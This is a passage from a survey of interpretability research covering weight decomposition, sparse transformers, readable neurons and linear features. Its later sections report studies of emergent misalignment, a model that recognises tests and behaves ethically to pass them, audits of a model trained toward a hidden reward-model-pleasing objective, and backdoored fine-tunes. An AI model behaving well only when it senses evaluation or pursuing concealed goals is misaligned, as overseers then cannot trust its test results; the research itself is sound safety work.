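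For CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages, the targeted method needed about 7% of the compute used to fully decompose the same four-layer model. It found 1,638 subcomponents. A model containing only these behaved much like the original on CSS but broke down on other languages. In English, it tended to predict "the" repeatedly.

Vigouroux and Sharkey also worked on a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. The model had memorised the usual abbreviations for the Python libraries numpy and pandas, "np" and "pd". The researchers selected two pairs of pieces, each with one piece specific to numpy and one specific to pandas, and swapped the writing directions within each pair. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. Although a short memorised phrase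 is an easy test case, this is stronger evidence of faithfulness than a good reconstruction score, because training never optimized for the swap and the researchers tried only those two pairs.

The subcomponents also depend on the choice of texts. When Vigouroux and Sharkey applied the targeted method to the same two phrases in the four-layer model, they found 77 subcomponents, whereas those phrases activate 1,708 in the full decomposition. Subcomponents that always act together on the target texts can merge into one, even if they have different functions on other texts. A targeted decomposition can therefore be faithful for its own task without revealing the units that the model uses across all text.

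A deeper problem affects every version of parameter decomposition. Suppose two mechanisms in a model, A and B, each supply the same fact, and either alone is enough for the right answer. VPD can give A an importance of 1 and B an importance of 0. Ablating B makes no difference as long as A stays on, so the decomposition passes every test. But someone who used the decomposition to remove the fact would delete only A, and the model would still answer correctly because of B.

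Vigouroux and Sharkey confirmed that this can happen by training a toy model to copy a number in two separate attention layers, where the decomposition missed many of the duplicate pieces. They also found preliminary signs of the problem in the CSS decomposition, but not in the one for numpy and pandas. For an auditor who needs to know that a model lacks a capability, missing duplicates is as serious as an incomplete list of features. Being able to ablate the idle parts shows that the remaining parts are sufficient, but it doesn't rule out that other parts could be sufficient too.

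### Trading ablation tests for scale

The most direct challenge to VPD comes from a method that combines weights with linear features. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that the weights alone don't determine which of the many possible decompositions is right, and that the activations can help to decide. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), trains an SAE and a set of rank-one weight pieces together. Each latent also acts as a switch for one piece. If x is the input to a matrix W and gᵢ is 1 when latent i is active and 0 otherwise, the pieces have to predict the matrix's output as

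Wx ≈ g₁(V₁ · x)U₁ + g₂(V₂ · x)U₂ + …

The latents also have to reconstruct the activations, which ties each piece to a feature. Training compares outputs at the matrix itself, so, unlike in VPD, the learning signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers.

Cao and colleagues ran both methods on one matrix from each of three models. They measured interpretability with the intruder test, for which guessing scores 0.2. They also removed the pieces with the greatest estimated effect on a chosen SAE feature and measured how specific the effect was, compared with removing random pieces. A score of 1 means no better than random:

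| Model | Intruder test, ASPD | Intruder test, VPD | Specific edits, ASPD | Specific edits, VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.37 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.20 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.22 | 6.7 | 0.9 |

On the two larger models, VPD's pieces were at best barely more interpretable than chance. Ignoring importances below 0.1, which had helped in Bushnaq and colleagues' tests, made little difference. A rival group ran these tests, and it applied VPD to single matrices, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed a whole model at once. VPD is also sensitive to its settings, and the editing test measures effects on SAE features, which suits a method that learns from activations. Even so, the results are a serious warning that success on a four-layer model may not carry over to larger ones.

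Features can give meaning to the pieces of a weight decomposition, and the weights can show how the model gets from one feature to the next. In a decomposition of GPT-2 small with ASPD, for example, one MLP piece reads features for news organisations such as NBC and Fox. It interacts most strongly with a second piece that writes to features for news in general, including newspapers and tabloids.

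But ASPD doesn't require the pieces to add up to the original matrix, or the model's output to stay the same when any combination of idle pieces is ablated. Cao and colleagues tried adding these requirements and left them out because the effects were mixed or harmful. By their definition, an ordinary transcoder also counts as a parameter decomposition. Their pieces may well be faithful, and the edits are some evidence of this, but the training doesn't rule out a lookup table like the one with 24 hours. The method that does test for such tables has so far worked only on small models, while ASPD works on larger ones.

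## Sparse weights and readable neurons, 2025 to 2026

SAEs, transcoders and weight decompositions all describe a network in terms of parts that a second round of training finds. When the result is hard to read or fails under ablation, researchers can't easily tell whether the problem lies in the network or in that second round of training. Describing a network by its own neurons and individual weights needs no error term. Most researchers had given up on neurons by 2023, because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things, but some have gone back to them since late 2025. One group trained models whose neurons and weights are easier to read, and others argue that the neurons of ordinary models were never as hard to read as they seemed.

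### Training a transformer with few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. A neuron with only a few nonzero weights can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so the model has little room to spread one concept over many coordinates. The zeros also give the stream's axes a meaning they lack in an ordinary model, because rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero.

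After every training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts with a dense model and gradually lowers the share of weights it keeps, down to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. This limit also applies to token embeddings and biases. A milder limit allows only a quarter of the activations at each point in the network to be nonzero.

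To measure how readable the models were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average value over the training text. The sparse model's circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those of a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Part of that gap may arise because the axes of a dense model's residual stream are arbitrary, and counting connections along arbitrary axes can make a simple circuit look large.

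The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer responds to any opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. Much later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing quote. The circuit's four components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so someone might be able to find the circuit by following the weights, without knowing the task in advance.

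Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a second head detects whether the average exceeds a threshold, which indicates a nested list. This method can fail on long inputs because the average falls as tokens are added. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, two open brackets give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so the model gets both cases right. After 40 tokens, the average for two brackets has dropped to 0.05, and the model treats the nested list as flat.

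Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then found it in the full model. That is strong evidence of mechanistic faithfulness, because the search for the circuit had rewarded only good answers on the original task. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, though they might do so for other reasons. The researchers also showed that ablating only the parts in a circuit severely damages performance on its task. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, at about a day's work each, and chose them because they looked simple.

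### What sparse weights cost

For a model of a given total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights improves both, because there are more possible positions for the same number of nonzero weights. But Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training is also very inefficient, since the optimiser computes an update for every weight, including those it then sets to zero. They concluded that such models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

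Gao and colleagues would have to connect a sparse model to a dense one to say anything about existing models. They tried this by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP layer. The sparse model and bridges are trained to let a computation switch from one model to the other at any layer and still give the dense model's output. Each bridge amounts to an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's residual stream, so the method again relies on a learned dictionary that may be wrong. Unlike ordinary SAE latents, these also have to work as inputs to the sparse model's next layer. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

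*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights in OpenAI's sparse coding model, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the dense model Pythia-70m. In the sparse models, a substantial share of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, and the zero weights need no explanation. This was not true of the dense models.

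### Circuits of ordinary neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues at Transluce and Stanford University returned to the neurons of ordinary models and argued that earlier comparisons between neurons and SAEs had used the wrong units. Researchers had counted the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, after the matrix W₂ has mixed the neurons together, and those axes are as arbitrary as the residual stream's. When Arora and colleagues counted the neurons themselves in Llama 3.1 8B, the circuits were about a hundred times smaller. This probably explains much of why neurons did poorly in Marks and colleagues' study of subject–verb agreement, whose sentences Arora and colleagues reused.

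A smaller gap remained, and it came from the way researchers estimated each neuron's effect. Averaging gradients over several points, as Marks and colleagues did, is slow and can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues instead used a method called RelP, which needs one backward pass. The score of a neuron with value v on one prompt and v′ on its counterpart is

(v − v′) × gradient of the model's preference with respect to v

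RelP calculates this gradient as if the attention proportions, the normalisation and the gates inside neurons were constants. Where the model multiplies two numbers, crediting each with the whole product would count it twice, so RelP credits each with half. These simplifications affect only which neurons are chosen, because the researchers tested the resulting circuits in the unmodified model.

About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on two measures, Marks and colleagues' faithfulness score and completeness. Completeness measures how much of the behaviour survives when only the circuit is ablated, and it should be close to zero. A backup mechanism outside the circuit would raise that score, so the result also suggests that there were few hidden duplicates for this task. SAE circuits were no smaller, even though they could include error terms. The findings held when the researchers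 chose the neurons without matched pairs of prompts, and they reported further support from two Gemma 2 models.

Arora and colleagues then repeated Lindsey and colleagues' state capitals case study in the chat version of Llama. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as mapping a city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the answer. At least in this case, then, neurons can support an analysis for which Anthropic had trained millions of transcoder latents. The score for the verb task, though, depends only on the model's preference between two forms of one verb. Two hundred neurons explain that choice, but predicting the next token from the whole vocabulary may take far more.

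### The car and the cat

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay attacking an idea he had helped to establish. His early work with Chris Olah studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network whose best-known polysemantic neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest that summarised an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that he now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape common to both.

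If that is right, the neuron is not an arbitrary mixture. But its value is no more informative, since a later layer that received only that value still couldn't tell a cat from a car.

Cammarata also withdrew the example that had introduced superposition to the field. In *Zoom In* (2020), he, Olah and others had shown a car neuron feeding into a set of dog neurons. They interpreted this as the network storing the car in a combination of dog neurons from which later neurons could recover it. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit that stores and recovers a feature this way. The first point can be checked in that network and, if true, invalidates the example. The second is weaker, because most researchers spent the following years studying dictionaries instead.

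He then retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were interpretable, compared with hardly any in the original. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also interpretable. Neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, while neurons in the larger ones covered particular kinds of car.

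A variation on the earlier example with four contexts shows why training might group related things. Contexts A, B, C and D are equally likely, and the model has one neuron that is on or off. A and B have the same correct next token, while C and D each have their own. If the neuron turns on for A and B, the model predicts perfectly when the neuron is on and has to split its prediction between two tokens when it is off, so the average loss is ½ ln 2, or 0.35. If the neuron turns on for A and C, the model always has to split its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. The loss is lower when the contexts that share a neuron have the same next token. The example doesn't cover what happens when a network runs out of contexts that go together, which is where superposition would predict arbitrary mixtures.

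Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The training history explains how the neuron's uses are related, but someone who has only the finished network still has to list both uses.

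### Auditing the neurons of Qwen3-32B

For language models, Cammarata's headline figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. They count neuron *poles* because a neuron in such a model can have either sign. Its value is a product of two readings of the residual stream h,

a = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

and it adds a × w to the stream, where g, u and w are fixed vectors. The function SiLU(z) is close to z when z is large and close to zero when z is far below zero, so the first factor acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the sign of u · h decides whether the neuron adds a multiple of w or of −w. The two poles can have different jobs.

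Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Results were far worse in 2023, when an OpenAI project he had started found about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable by its loosest measure, and the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' study scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

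The percentage depends heavily on how weak a response one counts. Bricken and colleagues had deliberately included weak responses when they scored neurons. Cammarata says that a lower threshold mostly adds related topics. His example is a neuron for the *Titanic* that responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which he would count as related. Some of the neuron's other responses seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat", and a tool that looked only at the preceding text had missed this. He warns against treating the percentage as precise, since it also depends on what the judge counts as one thing, and a generous enough judge could find a theme in almost any list.

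The essay drew wide attention, and *Media Monitor* reports several objections from *MIT Technology Review*. Chris Potts, of Stanford University, considered it little more than a hunch and thought it made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the state of interpretability. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

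Hilton's point holds even if the audit is right, because someone could describe nearly any neuron on request and still have explained almost none of what the model does with its neurons. Nanda's verdict is consistent with his team's earlier change of direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and his colleagues wrote that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe.

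### How much the strongest neurons do

Potts's complaint is now partly out of date, because Goodfire published measurements three weeks later. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in this model consists of many small MLPs, called experts. A router selects a few of them for each token, and a shared expert processes every token.

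When Tigges and colleagues ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron values in the chosen experts on each pass through the model, its loss rose by only 2.9%. This addresses much of the worry about thresholds, because a description can reasonably leave out weak responses if they barely affect the predictions.

However, the loss is an average, so a small rise may hide severe damage on a few tokens. If the original loss were 2, a rise of 2.9% would lower the typical probability of the correct token by about 6%. If the whole rise fell on one token in a hundred, the correct token's probability in those cases would drop by a factor of about 330. For comparison, a 2.9% rise in the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed would have wasted between 18% and 73% of its training compute.

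Tigges and colleagues judge a neuron primarily by the computations it takes part in, and only secondarily by whether the texts that activate it share a topic. They traced which earlier parts of the model drive a neuron and which later parts use its output, then grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

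AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, because even a description as loose as "American states" would separate passages about Colorado from random ones. In a harder test, the model guessed the neuron's value token by token in the range where it is strongly active. Replacing the true values with these guesses undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. The descriptions also let the agents write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens of existing text, which would be unlikely if the descriptions only summarised familiar examples.

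### How many neurons one token needs

All of those sparsity figures come from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the LessWrong user inneratom-ai reports a comparison of 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It allowed each model the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons it had to keep on each token. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller *share* of their neurons but a larger *number*:

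| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons per token, smallest model | Neurons per token, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 | 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 | 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 | 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 | 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Both sides can cite these results, because neurons become more selective as models grow, but no person could read a list of 286,000 of them to understand one prediction.

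The number is probably higher than necessary, because the method keeps the strongest neurons, and a strong neuron may have little effect on the output. Ranking neurons by estimated effect, as Arora and colleagues did, might shorten the list, but probably not to a few hundred neurons for every token.

inneratom-ai also questions how far the Goodfire figure carries over to other designs. The 7.8% of neurons that Tigges and colleagues kept leaves out the shared expert, which they didn't ablate. Counting it raises the share to about 18%, or to 12% if one ranks all the neurons together. The router may also make neurons look cleaner than they are. A neuron that would respond to both computer code and recipes looks specialised if the router sends it only code. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens into groups with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost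 as selective as the router did. Nobody has yet run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

The choice of text also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), another LessWrong post, points out that people wanted interpretability because models do unexpected things in unfamiliar situations. An explanation of a neuron should therefore predict more than one could guess by reading the prompt. The post proposes testing the methods on text such as jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. The texts that Goodfire's agents invented go somewhat beyond ordinary data, but they show only that a description can predict when a neuron will be very active. Some unusual prompt might still activate the neuron for a different reason,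 which is the case an auditor would care about.

### Judging neurons by what they write

Most earlier studies asked what makes a neuron active. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what an active neuron adds to the residual stream. Many different inputs can activate a neuron, but it can only add a multiple of the same vector w, so each neuron works like a steering vector that the model switches on in certain contexts.

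One neuron in the 28th layer of Llama 3.1 8B is active for a prompt about a password cracker and for another about the author of a Gospel. The topics have nothing in common, and an automatic description of the neuron based on when it is active doesn't explain the connection. But the program is called John the Ripper, and the Gospel is John's. In both cases the neuron promotes the word "John". (Its gate opens only when its value is negative, so it does this by adding a multiple of −w.)

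A truly mixed output would be a vector w that promotes two unrelated concepts at once, so that the model couldn't use one without the other. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons had mixed outputs in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result is narrower than the claim that neurons have one meaning, because a neuron without a mixed output can still respond to many unrelated inputs. For a circuit, though, a neuron's output matters more than what it responds to, because later layers receive only the output.

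They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were more scattered, and it usually took changes to many neurons to make the model get one wrong, although those neurons generally stood for things related to the fact. A person can therefore read the parts of a fact, but removing one of them usually won't delete it.

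In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers tried single neurons on practical tasks, choosing each neuron by what activates it and what it writes. As detectors of harmful text, neurons generally beat searches for keywords or similar passages but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they did about as well as trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that others had fine-tuned. "Unlearning" methods are supposed to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, but most of those the researchers tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and neurons helped show how.

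Steering with a neuron adds a direction, w, to the residual stream. These results therefore support the idea that such directions carry meaning, while locating the mechanisms in neurons.

### Superposition between the layers

Linda Linsefors makes a similar distinction in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026). She says that a typical transformer compresses features into nearly perpendicular directions in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. She restricts the claim to well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress features.

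Her first reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. In the example with three features in two dimensions, a ReLU removed the stray readings of −0.5. A neuron that detects one feature can likewise filter out interference from the residual stream by staying inactive until that feature is clearly present. If the neuron detects several unrelated features, it has to use one threshold for all of them, and more interference passes to the next layer. Linsefors thinks that correcting such errors by other means would probably use more resources than it saves.

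She also argues that the residual stream needs compression much more, because it has fewer dimensions than a single MLP layer has neurons and has to carry the output of every layer. Theoretical work by Garg and colleagues and others supports her argument, since storing many features is far easier than computing with them. But theorists have constructed networks that compute more functions than they have neurons, so her argument is about what training is likely to favour, not what is possible.

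Her last reason comes from VPD, the method for decomposing weights. In Bushnaq and colleagues' four-layer model, VPD found that the MLP layers had fewer live pieces than neurons. If each layer packed many more mechanisms than neurons into its weights, one would expect more pieces than neurons. This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because VPD's training penalizes the use of pieces, the pieces don't reproduce the model perfectly, and they differ between runs. VPD might also miss mechanisms that the model seldom uses.

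Linsefors herself raises the objection that language models know far more facts than they have neurons. The "John" neuron suggests an answer. If each fact draws on several neurons and each neuron serves many facts, there are far more possible combinations than neurons. A hundred neurons, for example, form 161,700 different groups of three. Each neuron can then keep one meaning, such as promoting "John", without any neuron standing for a whole fact.

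Whether that counts as superposition depends partly on the definition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a LessWrong essay, defines superposition as linearly representing more features than there are dimensions. A layer that stores facts in this way fits the definition if each fact counts as a feature with its own direction across the neurons, even though every neuron is readable, but not if only the reusable parts count as features. Linsefors doubts that superposition is a very useful concept in practice.

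### From readable neurons to the whole computation

Neurons do well on some of the conditions for a sparse faithful decomposition. Each neuron's weights are simple, and together they add up exactly to the MLP layer's weight matrices. They also don't come from a second training run, which might have learned a lookup table. Given the counts above, it is doubtful that few enough neurons matter on each input in large models. Tigges and colleagues showed that the weak neurons can all be removed at once, but the definition requires that any combination of them can be removed. Even VPD, which trains against searches for the most damaging combination, failed under such a search.

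Several neurons may also form a mechanism that their separate meanings don't reveal. In the earlier example, three neurons jointly approximated x². Each is easy to describe on its own, since it measures how far x is above 0, 1 or 2, but a correct list of these descriptions wouldn't mention squaring. Cammarata conceded that how to understand such combinations is an open question. The modes that Goodfire traces through neighbouring parts of the network are one way to approach it.

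The connections between neurons are also a difficulty. Neurons influence each other through the residual stream, where Linsefors does expect superposition, so interference weights should appear between neurons as they do between latents. According to *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Anthropic's researchers had found that many links between latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, which form nearly a trillion pairs.

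Tracing one prompt at a time avoids most of this, as it does for transcoders, but explains only that prompt. Sparse training removes most of the links, which is why researchers could follow nine connections from an opening quote to a closing one. Work on ordinary models also leaves part of attention unexplained. Arora and colleagues' method for choosing neurons treats the attention proportions as constants, and the audits by Cammarata and by Tigges and colleagues cover only the MLP layers. Readable neurons can therefore help explain what information is available to an attention head, but not why the head attends to some positions more than others.

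## What linear features still explain, 2025 to 2026

Weight decompositions and readable neurons may one day give a better account of how models compute. Meanwhile, researchers who need to know why a particular model misbehaves often start with directions in its activations. How much their results support linear features depends on which of three claims one has in mind:

- *A direction predicts behaviour.* Projecting activations onto it shows what a model is doing or about to do, even on texts that played no part in finding it.
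- *A direction causes behaviour.* Adding it to the activations, or removing it, changes what the model does in the way its label suggests.
- *A direction is a unit of computation.* The network's own mechanisms write to it and read from it as a single variable.

Tests on new texts can show that a direction predicts something, but showing that it causes something requires an intervention. A car's fuel gauge, for example, predicts when the car will stop, but pushing the needle up doesn't put petrol in the tank. Even a successful intervention doesn't show that the direction is a unit. In the earlier example, steering along a direction for "the" in physics texts worked perfectly, although the network handled "the" and "physics" separately. To show that a direction is a unit, researchers have to find the parts of the network that use it, or show that the rest of the activation can't do the same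 job.

### A persona behind emergent misalignment

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for its cause inside GPT-4o. They fine-tuned copies of the model on wrong answers in single fields, such as health, law or car maintenance, and the copies misbehaved far outside those fields.

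They then used an SAE with 2.1 million latents to compare the models before and after fine-tuning on the same prompts. They ranked the latents by how much their average activity had risen and tested the top ones by steering. The most influential was a "toxic persona" latent, which in ordinary text was active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding its direction to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model reduced them. Its activity could also predict which fine-tuned models would misbehave. In one case, about 120 examples of good behaviour were enough to reverse the misalignment.

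This is strong evidence that a direction can predict and cause behaviour. The researchers didn't have to guess in advance that a persona was involved, and they trained the SAE on the original model, so the misaligned models couldn't have shaped its dictionary. The evidence that the direction is a unit of computation is weaker, because other latents, including some for sarcasm, had similar effects, and the comparison doesn't show which weights activate the persona after fine-tuning.

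Shone and Dunlap studied fine-tuned models with emergent misalignment, backdoors, or traits learned from another model's apparently unrelated output. They compared each neuron with its counterpart in the base model and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. This fits OpenAI's account, in which narrow training strengthens a persona that the model already had.

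### Directions in alignment audits

Claude Sonnet 4.5 posed a different problem. As Nanda, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind recount, its rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. A team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic found a direction v for evaluation awareness and subtracted it from the activations while the model ran:

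h′ = h − αv

Misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The original score had therefore reflected the model's awareness of the tests as well as its behaviour.

Another possible explanation, which Nanda and colleagues mention but consider unlikely, is that the vector contained something related to misbehaviour. Suppose v = e − 0.2m, where e is evaluation awareness and m is a tendency to misbehave. Subtracting 5v removes five units of e but also adds one unit of m, so the intervention itself would create some of the misconduct it seems to uncover. SAEs might have supplied a cleaner vector, and the DeepMind team said it would have expected them to help with such an abstract concept, but they did no better than ordinary steering.

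Auditors of real models have no known answer to check their findings against. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) provided one by training a model to pursue a secret goal, which was to please the flawed reward models that developers use to score answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the goal, and three found it, using methods that included SAEs. However, the researchers had given the teams a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious. Nanda and colleagues therefore thought that some of the solutions amounted to a fancy way of searching text by meaning, which might not work on a model whose goal had arisen by accident.

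A newer method avoids this dependence on the training data, but it doesn't use linear features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. AI agents given these descriptions outperformed other approaches at investigating deliberately misaligned models, and could succeed without seeing the training data. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention it. Because training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true explanations, the researchers checked these cases with other methods. The results show that useful accounts of activations don't have to be lists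 of directions.

A smaller study comes closer to showing that a direction is a unit of computation. In Anthropic's November 2025 research update, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it got all of them right. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing.

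They traced the failure to some attention heads, where a feature for refusal in the query interacted with features for harm in the keys and lowered attention to the correct answer. Steering against one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, restoring about 58 of the 67 lost answers. Because the researchers knew which part of the network used the direction and how, the result supports a claim about one mechanism in one task, though the features still came from a learned dictionary.

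### Discovering concepts and detecting them

The audits suggest a division of labour between SAEs and purpose-built datasets. Nanda and colleagues concluded that SAEs are powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but that researchers who already have a specific target do better to build a dataset for it. Their examples of discovery include features that distinguish people and things a model can recall facts about from those it can't. Steering with one of these features affected whether the model replied that it didn't know. The search that found the features made no reference to refusals, so this effect was better evidence of a real connection than it would have been if the search had selected for it.

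Probes have an advantage in detection because they are trained on labelled examples. A probe can use any direction that separates those examples, whereas an SAE's dictionary is fixed before anyone specifies what to detect, such as harmful requests. Suppose harmful intent is the sum of ten independent signals with equal variance, and the SAE has one latent for each. A probe can add up all ten signals, but any single latent has a correlation of only 1/√10, or about 0.32, with the total. Using all ten latents would solve this if the SAE had preserved all ten signals and someone could identify them.

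When a linear probe beats an SAE on new data, as happened in most of the earlier tests, a single direction carries enough information for the task. This is evidence for linear directions and against that SAE's dictionary, but only as tools for prediction, because the model itself may not use the probe's direction.

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective. However, Nanda and colleagues cite a study in which SAEs seemed to make better classifiers of personal information, although they lost to other methods on English-only data. An SAE is also useful before detection begins, since people can't label examples of a hidden persona until they suspect it exists.

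### How the Jacobian lens reads concepts

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a dictionary of directions that needs neither labelled examples nor an SAE. Each direction stands for one token in the model's vocabulary, and that token is its label. The J-lens is meant to find concepts that the model could put into words, whether or not it is about to do so.

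Let h be the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. A small change to h affects the final residual stream at the same position and at every later one, and the Jacobian gives the size of the effect. Anthropic's researchers averaged this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts resembling the training text:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for all t′ ≥ t

They then used J in place of all the remaining layers. The model normally turns its final residual stream into a score for each token with a matrix W, called the unembedding, so the lens does the same:

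scores = W × norm(J h)

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step. Each row of WJ is a direction in the residual stream, and apart from the rescaling, the score for "soccer" is the dot product of h with the "soccer" row. Sorting the scores gives a list of words. The readout is therefore a set of linear projections, even though the network between h and the output is highly nonlinear.

Averaging over contexts separates a direction's general tendency from its role in one context. Suppose adding a little of direction a raises the score for "soccer" by 2 in half of all contexts and has no effect in the rest, while direction b raises it by 4 in half and lowers it by 4 in the other half. On a single prompt, b might look better for soccer, but the averages are 1 for a and 0 for b. The lens will therefore find a and miss b, even if b is important to the computation.

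The logit lens, an older method, skips this step and applies W directly to h, which is the same as setting J to the identity matrix. It works well in late layers, whose directions already resemble those of the final layer. The J-lens gives readable results in earlier layers, although its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The tuned lens uses a linear map trained to match the model's eventual output. Anthropic's researchers found that it tends to show the final answer and miss the steps before it.

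### From words in the lens to causes of behaviour

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while evaluating 3² − 2 without writing out the calculation. Halfway through the word "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". None of these words appeared in the model's output. When the instructions didn't mention such a task, the target concepts almost never appeared in the lens. So the directions can reveal intermediate results that a person reading the output would miss.

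To test causation, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category and then name it. If the activation has coordinates c₁ and c₂ along the directions for "soccer" and "rugby", v₁ and v₂, they exchanged the two coordinates:

h′ = h + (c₂ − c₁)v₁ + (c₁ − c₂)v₂

The swap changed only the components in the plane of the two directions, and the model output rugby instead of soccer. Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely outputs 88% of the time.

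Some success was inevitable because the lens selects directions for their average effect on the output. A more informative test injected a concept such as "lightning" while the model was reading a question about whether someone had planted a thought in it. The model named the concept in most trials, but only where its answer to the question called for it. The direction carried information the model could use later, without making it say the word immediately.

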